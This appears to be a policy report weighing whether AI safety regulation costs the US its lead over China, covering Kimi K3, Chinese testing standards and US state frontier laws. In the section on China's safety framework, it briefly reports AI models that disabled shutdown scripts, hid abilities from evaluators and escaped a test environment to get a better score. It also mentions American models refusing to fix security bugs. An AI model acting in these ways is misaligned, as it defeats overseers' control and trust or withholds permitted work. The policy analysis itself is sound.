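### Kimi K3 in the regulation debate

Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described "alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington" on the day of the release. Within two days, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) softened "erased" to "all but erased". The first article was also more careful than its headline. It said Kimi K3 matched models that had defined the American frontier "just weeks ago", and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building their successors.

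Much of the apparent collapse in the US lead came from comparing two different measures. Axios and *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift*, in the Washington Examiner, both contrasted CAISI's April estimate of an eight-month US lead with Kimi K3's rankings on Arena. Arena ranks models by popular vote, so a model can come first there and still be months behind on CAISI's benchmarks.

Epoch's index gives a fairer comparison because it applies the same method to both dates. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, was five to eight months behind in April, depending on the American model used for comparison. By the same two counts, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind in July, so China had narrowed the gap by somewhere between a few weeks and three months. Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks" agrees with the Artificial Analysis index, but that index gave the smaller gap of the two.

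The claims about price were also less precise than the data. Axios said Kimi K3 might rival the best American systems "at a fraction of the cost". According to Flanders-China, Artificial Analysis put the average cost per task at $0.95 for Kimi K3, $1.06 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 was about 65 percent cheaper than Fable 5 but only 10 percent cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also hard to get. The Nightly (2026), reprinting a *Washington Post* article, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days to save resources for existing customers.

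Sacks used the release of Kimi K3 to oppose regulation. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes him saying that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Axios read his post as a possible reply to that plan.

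Kimi K3 is not evidence that such a rule would make America lose its lead, because no such rule was in force. The government's review of new models was voluntary, and Chinese developers had narrowed the gap while Washington regulated lightly. Sacks could reasonably answer that a small lead leaves no room for new delays, but that argument requires an estimate of the delay, and he gave none. His complaint about data centers is stronger, since a ban on building them would directly reduce the compute available to American developers.

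According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, he also said Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that American models refused to handle. If so, safeguards made the American models less useful for defending computer systems. But such refusals are a reason to improve the safeguards, and they would not slow the training of the next model.

Axios also raised a problem for supporters of regulation. American officials can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights, and after that anyone can run it. An approval rule that covers only American developers would leave some dangerous models in circulation. This supports the claim that restraint is partly futile, but only to the extent that the Chinese model is as dangerous as its American competitors. On the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 was much weaker at cyberattacks.

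People also disagreed about how much of Kimi K3 was Moonshot's own achievement. Dean Ball of OpenAI called it "a very good model" and said distillation could not explain its performance. Kyle Chan of Brookings said it proved that China's abilities were real. But Chris McGuire, speaking to the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude when users ask. Both views could be right, since a capable laboratory can also distill another company's model. If Moonshot did so, its future progress would depend more on American developers, though Kimi K3 would be just as capable today.

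Other analysts, cited in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026), thought Kimi K3 exposed the limits of chip controls and raised doubts about how much American companies were spending. Fedasiuk thought China had caught up, but he did not conclude that America should drop safety rules. He told the *Washington Post* that the race would now be about "deploying frontier capability not building it", and he reportedly considered the chip controls useful because they slow China's expansion. Even someone who accepts the most alarming estimate therefore needs a separate argument for deregulation.

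### Would any gap count against the argument?

Opponents of regulation have used both a large American lead and a small one as reasons not to regulate, so it's unclear what size of lead would permit a safety law. In May 2026, Trump said America was "leading everybody" and refused to sign an order that might get in the way. In June, Sacks warned that overregulation could waste a lead of six to nine months. In July, he treated Kimi K3's near parity as a reason to avoid approval rules.

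Defenders can answer this, but the answer depends on why they think the lead is valuable. Suppose first that the United States needs some minimum lead, *T*, to be safe. In the notation used earlier, a measure then does serious damage only if the lead starts at or above *T* and ends below it:

*T* ≤ *L* < *T* + *d* − *c*

On this view, the size of the gap matters a great deal. Suppose that any lead between four and nine months is equally likely, that China does not slow down, and that America only needs to stay level (*T* = 0). A law that delays America by two weeks would then never eliminate the lead, while a six-month pause would have a 40 percent chance of doing so. If America instead needed a lead of at least five months, the law would have a 10 percent chance of taking the lead below that minimum, and the pause an 80 percent chance. There would also be a 20 percent chance that the lead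 was too small before either policy took effect.

A defender may instead think that every month of lead is worth about the same, as Prasad and Welch's picture of a race without a finish line might suggest. They could then oppose a delay without contradicting themselves, whether the lead is large or small. But the harm from a delay would then depend only on its length. If China doesn't slow down, a law that causes a two-week delay does one-thirteenth of the harm of a six-month pause, and even a modest safety benefit might justify it.

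Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a third answer. He expects AI to speed up AI research so sharply that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). A small delay could then matter far more near the time of that speed-up than it does now. But Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to have a large lead so that it can "cash in" part of that lead to make its systems safe. Under both his plan and Amodei's, a large enough lead is a reason to slow down.

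Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would happen in practice, because the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligent AI would be safe. Trump's response to the May order supports their doubt, since he believed the lead was large and still refused to give up any of it. Sacks says the government can address risks "in a targeted way" without approval rules. To show that the size of the gap matters to his argument, he would need to say how large a lead would make an approval rule acceptable.

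## Does China regulate its own AI, and have the rules slowed it?

China has been regulating AI since 2021. Sheehan counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations and considers them the most extensive and burdensome in the world. Yet David Sacks complained in January 2025 that Biden had restrained American AI companies without knowing whether China would follow. If strict rules make a country fall behind, China should have fallen behind.

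### The binding rules

The Chinese government began by regulating recommendation algorithms, the software that selects which posts, videos or products people see online. Companies had to file information about these algorithms with the authorities, and later rules on other kinds of AI used the same filing system.

Rules on synthetic media, such as deepfakes, took effect in January 2023 and required providers to "dispel rumors". Latham & Watkins' *China's New AI Regulations* explains that providers also had to file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which published its first list of filings that June.

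The most important rules came after ChatGPT. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on August 15 of that year and apply to chatbots, image generators and similar services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", prevent discrimination, use lawfully obtained training data and respect intellectual property. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. Inspectors can require providers to explain their training data and how their algorithms work. Penalties include warnings, correction orders and, in serious cases, suspension of the service.

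The same measures require providers to label generated images and video. Sheehan wrote in June 2026 that over the previous two years the government had widened its attention beyond censorship to mandatory labels on AI-generated content, psychological harm to users and job losses caused by AI. Labeling burdens the companies that run AI services but does little to slow the training of a better model.

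The newest rules, in force since July 15, 2026, cover AI services that imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. They add to the earlier rules without replacing them, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Providers may not encourage emotional dependence, manipulate users into unreasonable decisions, or offer minors a virtual partner or relative. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must send regulators a safety assessment, according to 张 and 蔡 (2026), in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*, a Southern Metropolis Daily guide. AFPBB News' *中国で7月から未成年者への仮想パートナー提供などのサービスを厳禁へ* says that children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services.

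China's rules on humanlike AI interaction services exempt customer service bots, work assistants and tools for study or research, as long as they involve no sustained emotional interaction (香港中通社, *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法*, 2026). The rules therefore leave out most of the uses that matter in competition with the United States.

### How a model gets approved

The 2023 measures say little about how to test a model. Technical standards supply the details, and the main one, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. A company that follows it and wants to launch a chatbot goes through roughly these steps:

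1. It samples each source of training data before collecting anything. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", it may not use that source. It samples the data again after collection.
2. It filters all the data. People then check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and 96 percent must pass. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98 percent must pass.
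3. It assembles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Seventeen of these concern "socialist core values" or discrimination, and each needs at least 50 questions. The others need at least 20 each.
4. It puts the questions to the model. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.
5. It tests when the model refuses to answer, using two more sets of at least 500 questions. The model should refuse the questions in one set and answer those in the other.
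6. It registers the model with the government and waits for regulators to clear it for release.
7. After release, it monitors the service and assesses the model again whenever it makes an important update.

The second set in step 5 includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes. A model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive would do badly on these, so the company has to train it to give acceptable answers. If a company sampled one answer to each of 2,000 questions, 200 of the answers could contain prohibited content and the model would still meet the 90 percent pass mark.

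Chinese AI companies helped to write the standard. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud are all among the organizations that drafted it.

Alibaba has to finish its tests and registration before it can offer a new chatbot to the Chinese public. The nearest American equivalent, the 30-day testing program in Trump's June 2026 order, is voluntary, so OpenAI can decline and release its model anyway. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment draws the same contrast between the companies' legal duties in The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*.

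The Chinese duty is clearly heavier, but it covers different dangers. The American program covers cybersecurity risks. The 31 risks listed in the Chinese standard do not include cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over AI, so a model could pass every test and still be very good at hacking.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

China deals with those dangers mostly in non-binding documents. The main one is a framework from TC260, the committee that also administers the testing standard. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls TC260 the country's most influential AI standards body. TC260 published the framework in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, TC260 already wrote in the first version that future AI might copy itself, seek power and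 compete with humans for control.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out two days after Amodei's essay on pacing and shares several of his concerns. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, which may exceed what humans can foresee or control. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* reports that the framework's appendix on AI agents recommends giving each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and getting human approval for high-risk actions.

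But the framework also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority", and it lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off the supply of chips and software. By that definition, getting more American chips could make China safer, whereas Amodei wants China to get fewer of them.

Companies don't have to follow the framework. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng, interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), says regulators can still use it as a standard when supervising companies, so companies have a reason to comply. That gives it more force than ordinary recommendations, but much less than the testing rules for chatbots.

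### Sheehan's rebuttal

Sheehan argues that China's record disproves the claim that regulating AI means falling behind. When the generative AI measures took effect in 2023, the best Chinese models were far behind American ones and the gap looked likely to grow. Chinese companies then produced models that could compete with America's, while complying with rules much heavier than anything in either version of Trump's testing order.

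He accepts that the rules at first delayed the release of Chinese models. Some companies waited several months for approval, and others looked at the requirements and gave up on generative AI in favor of industrial applications.

Sheehan also says that regulation "didn't cause" China to catch up and that Washington shouldn't simply copy Beijing. In his view, policy matters much less than money, talent and computing power, and China produces more top AI researchers than any other country. He thinks it also helped that China passed narrow rules quickly and revised them often, an approach officials call "small, fast, flexible", instead of writing one comprehensive law. Regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022, but years of reviewing test results have made them faster and more reasonable.

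He therefore concludes only that a country can regulate AI and still compete. The columnist Thorbecke goes a little further in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, saying that because China's rules are burdensome, American lawmakers can no longer use China as an excuse for inaction.

Estimates of China's lag mostly support Sheehan's account, though "largely caught up" is generous. On Epoch's index, the lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, nine months after the measures took effect. Estimates from late 2026 put it at about six to nine months. The measures can't explain most of the early gap, because Chinese researchers were already describing a lag of two or three years before the measures existed.

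### Rules for services, not for training

The most serious problem with the comparison is that China mainly regulates what companies offer the public. The 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without providing it to the public. DeepSeek can train a larger model, test it and use it for its own research without a security assessment under these measures.

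The delays Sheehan describes were therefore to releases, and a company could train its next model while it waited for approval. The rules do require companies to check and filter training data, which takes time and may rule out some useful sources, but they don't limit how large a model can be or how fast a company can improve it.

Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* infers that Beijing's top priority is to keep control of information, and notes that providers face lighter pre-release requirements for other risks. A defender of the China argument can fairly say that China has never tried the kind of restraint that opponents of a pause worry about most.

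China's experience is good evidence against Trump's objection to a 90-day voluntary review, because Chinese developers narrowed the gap despite compulsory reviews that sometimes took months. It is also some evidence against the claim that requiring developers to test models and file documents will ruin a country's AI industry. But it provides very little evidence about the effects of a six-month halt in training or a speed limit on AI research done by AI.

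### How strictly does China enforce the rules?

There is some evidence, most of it indirect, that Chinese regulators often overlook violations. If they do, developers have carried a lighter burden than the written rules suggest. CSET, the Georgetown research center that translated the 2025 standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

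The government also weakened the 2023 measures before they took effect. According to a comparison by Tech Jack Solutions, a technology vendor, the April draft would have required a security assessment from every provider before launch and covered services regardless of their audience. The draft also required training data to be true and accurate, whereas the final text calls for providers to take "effective measures" to improve the data's quality. More recently, China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but the newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the clause created no new legal requirements.

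*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which the balance between control and growth shifts with how China sees its economy and its technological position. This suggests that Chinese officials accept a version of the China argument, since fear of falling behind gives them a reason to loosen their rules. It also weakens the rebuttal, because China may have caught up partly by relaxing the rules when they threatened to slow it down.

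Approval doesn't seem to be a major obstacle now. Thorbecke cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models, and Interconnects reported that Z.ai probably releases its models within days of finishing them. Z.ai's speed is weak evidence about approval times, because publishing a model's weights is different from opening a chatbot to the Chinese public. Still, both reports fit Sheehan's view that enforcement has become more streamlined.

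Chinese regulators can informally relax a rule when it causes trouble, but American officials and courts may have less freedom to ignore a law's requirements. A milder American law could therefore delay companies more than the comparison with China suggests, especially if fear of lawsuits makes them cautious.

### Catching up and leading

China also regulated AI while its developers were behind, when American developers had already shown which methods worked. A Chinese company that lost three months to testing could make up some of that time by studying newer American models. The leading American laboratories have nobody ahead of them to learn from, so a similar delay might slow them more.

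This objection is reasonable but easy to exaggerate. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan says that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain China's progress. He points to original Chinese research that American scientists recognize, and to the high proportion of Chinese researchers at leading conferences, as much as half at one in 2022. Chinese developers did much of this work themselves while the rules were in force.

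Being behind may have made regulation easier for China in another way. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies now debate. If it isn't, China has not yet had to decide, as the United States did with Mythos, whether to hold back its best model because of what the model could do.

### Might China have moved faster without the rules?

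Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without regulation. Some of the companies that left generative AI might have built good models, and the engineers who filtered data for political content could have done more useful work. *The New York Times* says access to chips has been the industry's main concern, but that the rules "add another layer of constraint". China's developers have faced American chip controls and Chinese regulation at the same time, so their overall progress doesn't show how much either one slowed them.

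The delay could be large enough to matter and still be hard to detect. If, hypothetically, the rules have delayed Chinese developers by two months in total, a lag of six to nine months would now be four to seven without them. A defender of the China argument who cares about every month of the lead could say that China's own regulations have helped keep America ahead.

This objection doesn't refute Sheehan's rebuttal, because he doesn't claim that regulation has no downsides. He is answering people who treat any AI rule as a threat to American leadership, and China's progress is strong evidence that they are wrong. It proves almost nothing against someone who says only that a particular rule would cause a delay of a particular number of weeks. That person needs an estimate of how much the rule would slow American developers, which can't be drawn from China's experience.

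### What the rules suggest about Beijing's willingness to slow down

In 2021 Eric Schmidt thought regulation wasn't holding China back. Two years later, Chinese regulators were keeping some companies' models off the market for months. Beijing has therefore been willing to give up some speed for a purpose it cares about, which is a reason to doubt the claim that China would never slow down.

But that purpose was mainly political control. The evidence that Beijing would slow down to prevent a catastrophe is much weaker. In one report, the state think tank CAICT classified loss of control over AI as a "medium-low" priority because it considered the danger severe but unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT still wanted the government to monitor the risk over the long term.

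Chinese policy has since moved somewhat closer to binding rules on these dangers. In guidelines issued in May 2026, regulators named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and called on developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI says would be the first in the world. If the final standard makes developers hold back a capable agent until they can control it, that will be much better evidence of Beijing's willingness to slow down than any of the chatbot rules.

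## Would state frontier AI laws measurably slow American developers?

Opponents of state frontier AI laws rarely say how many days the laws would delay developers, and China's experience can't provide an estimate. The laws set out the extra work developers have to do. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has estimated the cost of that work, and his figures imply a delay of a few days.

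### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law. All three apply to anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They place heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The table draws on GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) for the text of California's law, the New York State Senate website for the amended RAISE Act, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* for a summary of the Illinois act. An asterisk marks duties that apply only to large developers.

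| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Publish and follow a safety framework* | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Publish a report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Include the results of risk assessments in that report* | Yes | Yes | Yes, in machine-readable form |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
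| Report on risks from using models internally* | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
| Hire an independent auditor* | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Register with the state and help pay for the program* | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

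The most important of these duties is to publish a safety framework, which describes how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what precautions it takes, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control. The states let the company choose its own tests and danger thresholds, but can fine it for breaking the rules it publishes.

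None of the laws limits the size of a training run or makes a developer wait for approval. Developers can publish the required report on the same day they release a new model, and a system card, the technical document they already publish with new models, can serve as that report. Any delay therefore comes from the testing, writing and legal review before release.

Large developers were already doing much of this work. California's legislature stated in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but it wanted a law because some companies' reports were inconsistent or inadequate. Anthropic supported the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. This suggests that at least one leading developer did not expect a serious delay, although a company that already meets a standard may also gain when the law imposes it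 on rivals.

### Do the laws apply to Chinese developers?

OpenAI's Chris Lehane complained in 2025 that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. The laws do not exempt foreign companies. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a large enough model, and the definition does not mention location. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", and deploying a model includes letting other people use or copy it. The New York law would therefore seem to cover a Chinese company that offered New Yorkers a chatbot or a downloadable model, if the model was large enough.

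Many Chinese models are probably exempt from state frontier AI laws because they were trained with too little compute. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with only about one twenty-fourth of the threshold. An American model trained with as little compute would also be exempt. Some newer Chinese models may exceed the threshold, but their developers would face the heavier duties only if they also had more than $500 million in revenue. Alibaba and Tencent earn far more than that, but a start-up such as Moonshot might not reach it.

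Enforcement would be even harder. A state attorney general would have to sue, and a company with no American offices or assets could ignore the judgment. Alibaba would risk more by ignoring one because its shares trade in New York. If a company had released an open-weight model, a fine could not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

Lehane is therefore right that the burden falls mainly on American developers, but this means only that *c*, the delay to Chinese developers, is close to zero. If compliance delays an American company by four days and a Chinese company not at all, the lead shrinks by four days.

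### Alexander's estimate

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already test models for dangerous abilities, have annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for OpenAI to do similar work, because companies pay higher salaries. He expects GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so at the lower figure testing would add 0.1 percent to the training cost.

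Alexander then asked people at AI laboratories whether this was realistic. They said most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total ten times higher, about 1 percent. He added perhaps another 1 percent for the next round of demands, which he expected to include outside audits and technology for tracking chips. The total of 2 percent reduces a tenfold compute advantage to a 9.8-fold one (10 ÷ 1.02).

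The estimate is transparent but rough. Its most important step, the tenfold increase from 0.1 to 1 percent to allow for staff and delay, is based on the opinions of unnamed employees. The result also depends heavily on the cost of a training run. If a run cost $2.5 billion instead of $25 billion, the same $25 million of testing would be 1 percent of the cost, and the tenfold increase would bring the total to 10 percent.

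Alexander's estimate also overstates the burden because it assigns the cost of all the testing to one training run, although the same team can test several models a year. It also includes the full cost of testing, although the law adds only the cost of tests the company would not have run anyway.

Critics have not offered a comparable figure for developers. CCIA's estimate of the value of preemption covers AI adoption and the federal budget, not how long a safety framework would delay a new model. A legislature's fiscal analysis wouldn't normally provide that figure either, because it covers a bill's cost to the government. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running the states' programs, but those charges are only a small part of a company's compliance costs.

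### Converting the cost into days

Alexander doesn't convert his percentages into time, but he does say that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth about one to two years. The conversion below uses that figure and is not his own. Let *T* be the time that tenfold compute is worth and *s* the share that a law adds to the cost of training. If each tenfold increase in compute brings the same amount of progress, the delay is:

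*d* = *T* × log₁₀(1 + *s*)

| Added cost | Delay if tenfold compute is worth one year | Delay if it is worth two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (testing alone) | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 1% (with staff and delay) | 1.6 days | 3.2 days |
| 2% (with later rules) | 3.1 days | 6.3 days |
| 10% (if Alexander is far too low) | 15 days | 30 days |

By Alexander's figures, the laws would delay American developers by about three to six days. If the delay were five times as long, it would be two to four weeks, which would still leave most of the American lead of roughly four to nine months.

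In Alexander's worst case, ten burdens that each cost 10 percent would double the cost of training. By the same formula, that would delay American developers by about three and a half to seven months, which could erase their lead. Critics who want to add up all the burdens have a point, but they need to identify ten laws that each cost as much as a tenth of a training run, and the three frontier laws, whose duties overlap, fall far short of that.

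The conversion assumes that a company has a fixed budget and pays for compliance by buying less compute. A company with money to spare might lose no compute. The conversion also assumes that tenfold compute is worth one to two years, which may be too high. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has about 16 times as much compute as China but leads by only about six and a half months. If compute explained the whole gap, tenfold compute would be worth five to six months, and a 2 percent cost would delay a company by about a day and a half. But Chinese developers also learn from American models, so the small gap may understate what compute is worth.

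The weakest assumption is that delay can be measured as a share of costs. A legal review can delay a model by two weeks even if the lawyers cost little. The effect on the American lead over China depends on whether the review holds up training or only the release.

### Legal caution

Some companies may do more than the laws require because they fear being sued. A $1 million fine is 0.004% of the cost of a $25 billion training run, so fines alone would not worry a large developer. But if a state attorney general accused a company of breaking its own safety rules, it could lose customers, and its published promises might become evidence in other lawsuits. Developers' lawyers would therefore have good reason to check every claim before a release.

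Several provisions limit this danger. The states do not punish false statements a company made reasonably and in good faith. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. In California, only the attorney general can seek the fines, though employees can sue if a company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. None of the three laws creates new liability for the harm a model causes, as SB 1047 would have done.

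Companies can also protect themselves by promising less, since each developer writes its own framework. A cautious lawyer might replace a specific commitment, such as a test before every release, with something vaguer. That would make the law less useful for safety but would not slow the company down.

### Do the states' rules conflict?

Law firms describe the same three statutes differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois act adds to "an emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act uses the same core template as the other two and closely follows their definitions and thresholds.

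Both descriptions are fair, but a company can handle most of the differences by following the strictest rule. If it reports every serious incident to all three states within 72 hours, it also meets California's 15-day deadline. New York requires the framework to explain the company's methods "in detail", and a detailed framework will also satisfy California and Illinois. The duplicated work is mainly sending similar documents to three agencies, registering in two states and paying two sets of fees. Skadden suggests that developers work out how to combine their compliance programs before the Illinois audits begin.

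The state laws could still conflict, because regulators might interpret the same words differently and New York's regulators can add requirements that other states lack. All three laws let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of at least some of the state's rules, which would reduce duplication if Congress acted. But as Morrison Foerster points out, Illinois will accept a federal system only if it requires independent audits, so a federal law without them would leave companies with separate duties in Illinois.

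### Smaller developers

The revenue threshold protects most small companies. A developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations but earns less than $500 million does not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. It still has to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. In California and New York, the fines for breaking the main rules apply only to large developers.

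A fast-growing start-up could still have trouble when it crosses the threshold, because it would have to set up in one year what Google or OpenAI built over several, with fewer lawyers. The laws would immediately cover a new laboratory that a large company controls, because they count affiliates' revenue. These costs might discourage a few challengers, but any company that can afford a training run of this size already has a lot of money.

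### Will the rules become stricter?

Alexander expected demands for independent audits to come next, and Illinois adopted such audits within about a year. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). On November 18, California published recommendations for further legislation. They include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to Varona (2026), *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

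New York could expand its rules without passing a new law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended RAISE Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write regulations. The act specifically allows the department to add reporting and publication requirements. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change which models and developers SB 53 covers.

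Legislators have also weakened these laws. California cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing it, and let companies submit their assessments of internal risks confidentially instead of publishing them. Governor Hochul complained that the original RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

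The record therefore supports the prediction that states will add more duties, but not that each law will lead to something drastic. Opponents can also fight a stricter bill when someone proposes it. To justify rejecting the present laws because of what might follow, they would need to show that passing a disclosure law makes a much more costly law likely, and that legislators would not reverse a mistake.

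### If AI speeds up AI research

A delay of a few days could matter more if, as Aschenbrenner expects, AI sharply speeds up AI research. If progress became five times as fast, a developer that lost six days would lose as much progress as it now makes in a month.

The delay would have to affect the research itself, however, not just the release of a finished model. The laws come closest to this in their rules on internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews the risks before using a new model extensively inside the company. If a developer promised to finish a week of tests before letting each new model work on its successor, the law would require it to keep that promise, and it could lose a week of very fast progress. The developer chooses the length of the tests but could not simply ignore them when a rival was close behind.

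### Could the laws help preserve the lead?

Alexander thinks it is too early to know whether safety laws would shorten or lengthen the American lead. His best reason is that the laws also address security. They require large developers to explain how they protect unreleased models, partly to prevent theft, and a Chinese spy who stole a finished model could remove much of the lead at once.

Suppose such a theft would shorten the lead by six months, and better security lowered the chance of one by 3 percentage points. On average, this would save about five days, roughly the same as the delay from the laws on Alexander's figures. The numbers for theft are hypothetical, and the laws may achieve less because they set no minimum level of security. A company that already protects its models well would only have to describe what it does.

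He also argues that modest rules now could prevent harsher ones later. If an AI system caused a disaster, frightened legislators might impose restrictions that delay American developers by far more than a few days. This is plausible, but it depends on the modest rules making a disaster less likely.

### Laws on businesses that use AI

The China argument applied better to Colorado's 2024 AI Act than to any of the frontier laws, because the act could have slowed AI adoption. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry also feared the act would make companies avoid doing business in the state.

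Nobody will find out whether they were right, because Colorado replaced the Colorado AI Act with SB 189 weeks before the act was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

Colorado's replacement AI law removes the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) says businesses will instead have to tell people when they use automated systems in important decisions, explain unfavorable outcomes, let people correct their data and offer meaningful human review. For example, a lender that uses AI to reject a loan application would need a process for meeting each requirement.

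Colorado's new framework is lighter than its 2024 act but could still slow adoption more than a frontier law does. It applies to ordinary businesses that have no AI safety team, and they have to deal with each affected person instead of publishing one document for each model. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation, a large sum for a small clinic. But some people may be more willing to accept AI decisions if they can challenge them, and many businesses will keep using AI for tasks the law does not cover.

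Alexander's percentages leave out these costs, because they cover only the training of models.

### What has happened since SB 53 took effect?

The simplest test is to compare American progress before and after January 2026. The scores below come from Epoch AI, and the rates are calculated from them. The first period runs from September 2024 to December 2025, and the second from December 2025 to the date in the table.

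| | Before SB 53 took effect | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best American model | 14.8 points a year | 15.0 points a year, to June 2026 |
| Best Chinese model | 14.5 points a year | 15.3 points a year, to May 2026, or 17.5, to July 2026 |

American progress did not slow in the first half of 2026. Record-setting models came out slightly more often, every 45 days on average compared with every 57 days before. Epoch describes the frontier as advancing in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year.

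Chinese models did improve faster than American ones after the law took effect, but most of that difference comes from Kimi K3, which came out in July. The American rate is just as sensitive to the choice of end date. It falls to about 12 points a year if the comparison ends on July 31, because no American model released in July beat Claude Fable 5's score from June.

The index is also too imprecise to detect the delay that Alexander's estimate implies. At 14 points a year, six days of progress is about a quarter of a point. Epoch's 90 percent interval for GPT-5.2 Pro, the best model when SB 53 took effect, is 4.2 points wide, which is more than three months of progress. The law could have delayed American developers by two weeks without a detectable effect on these scores.

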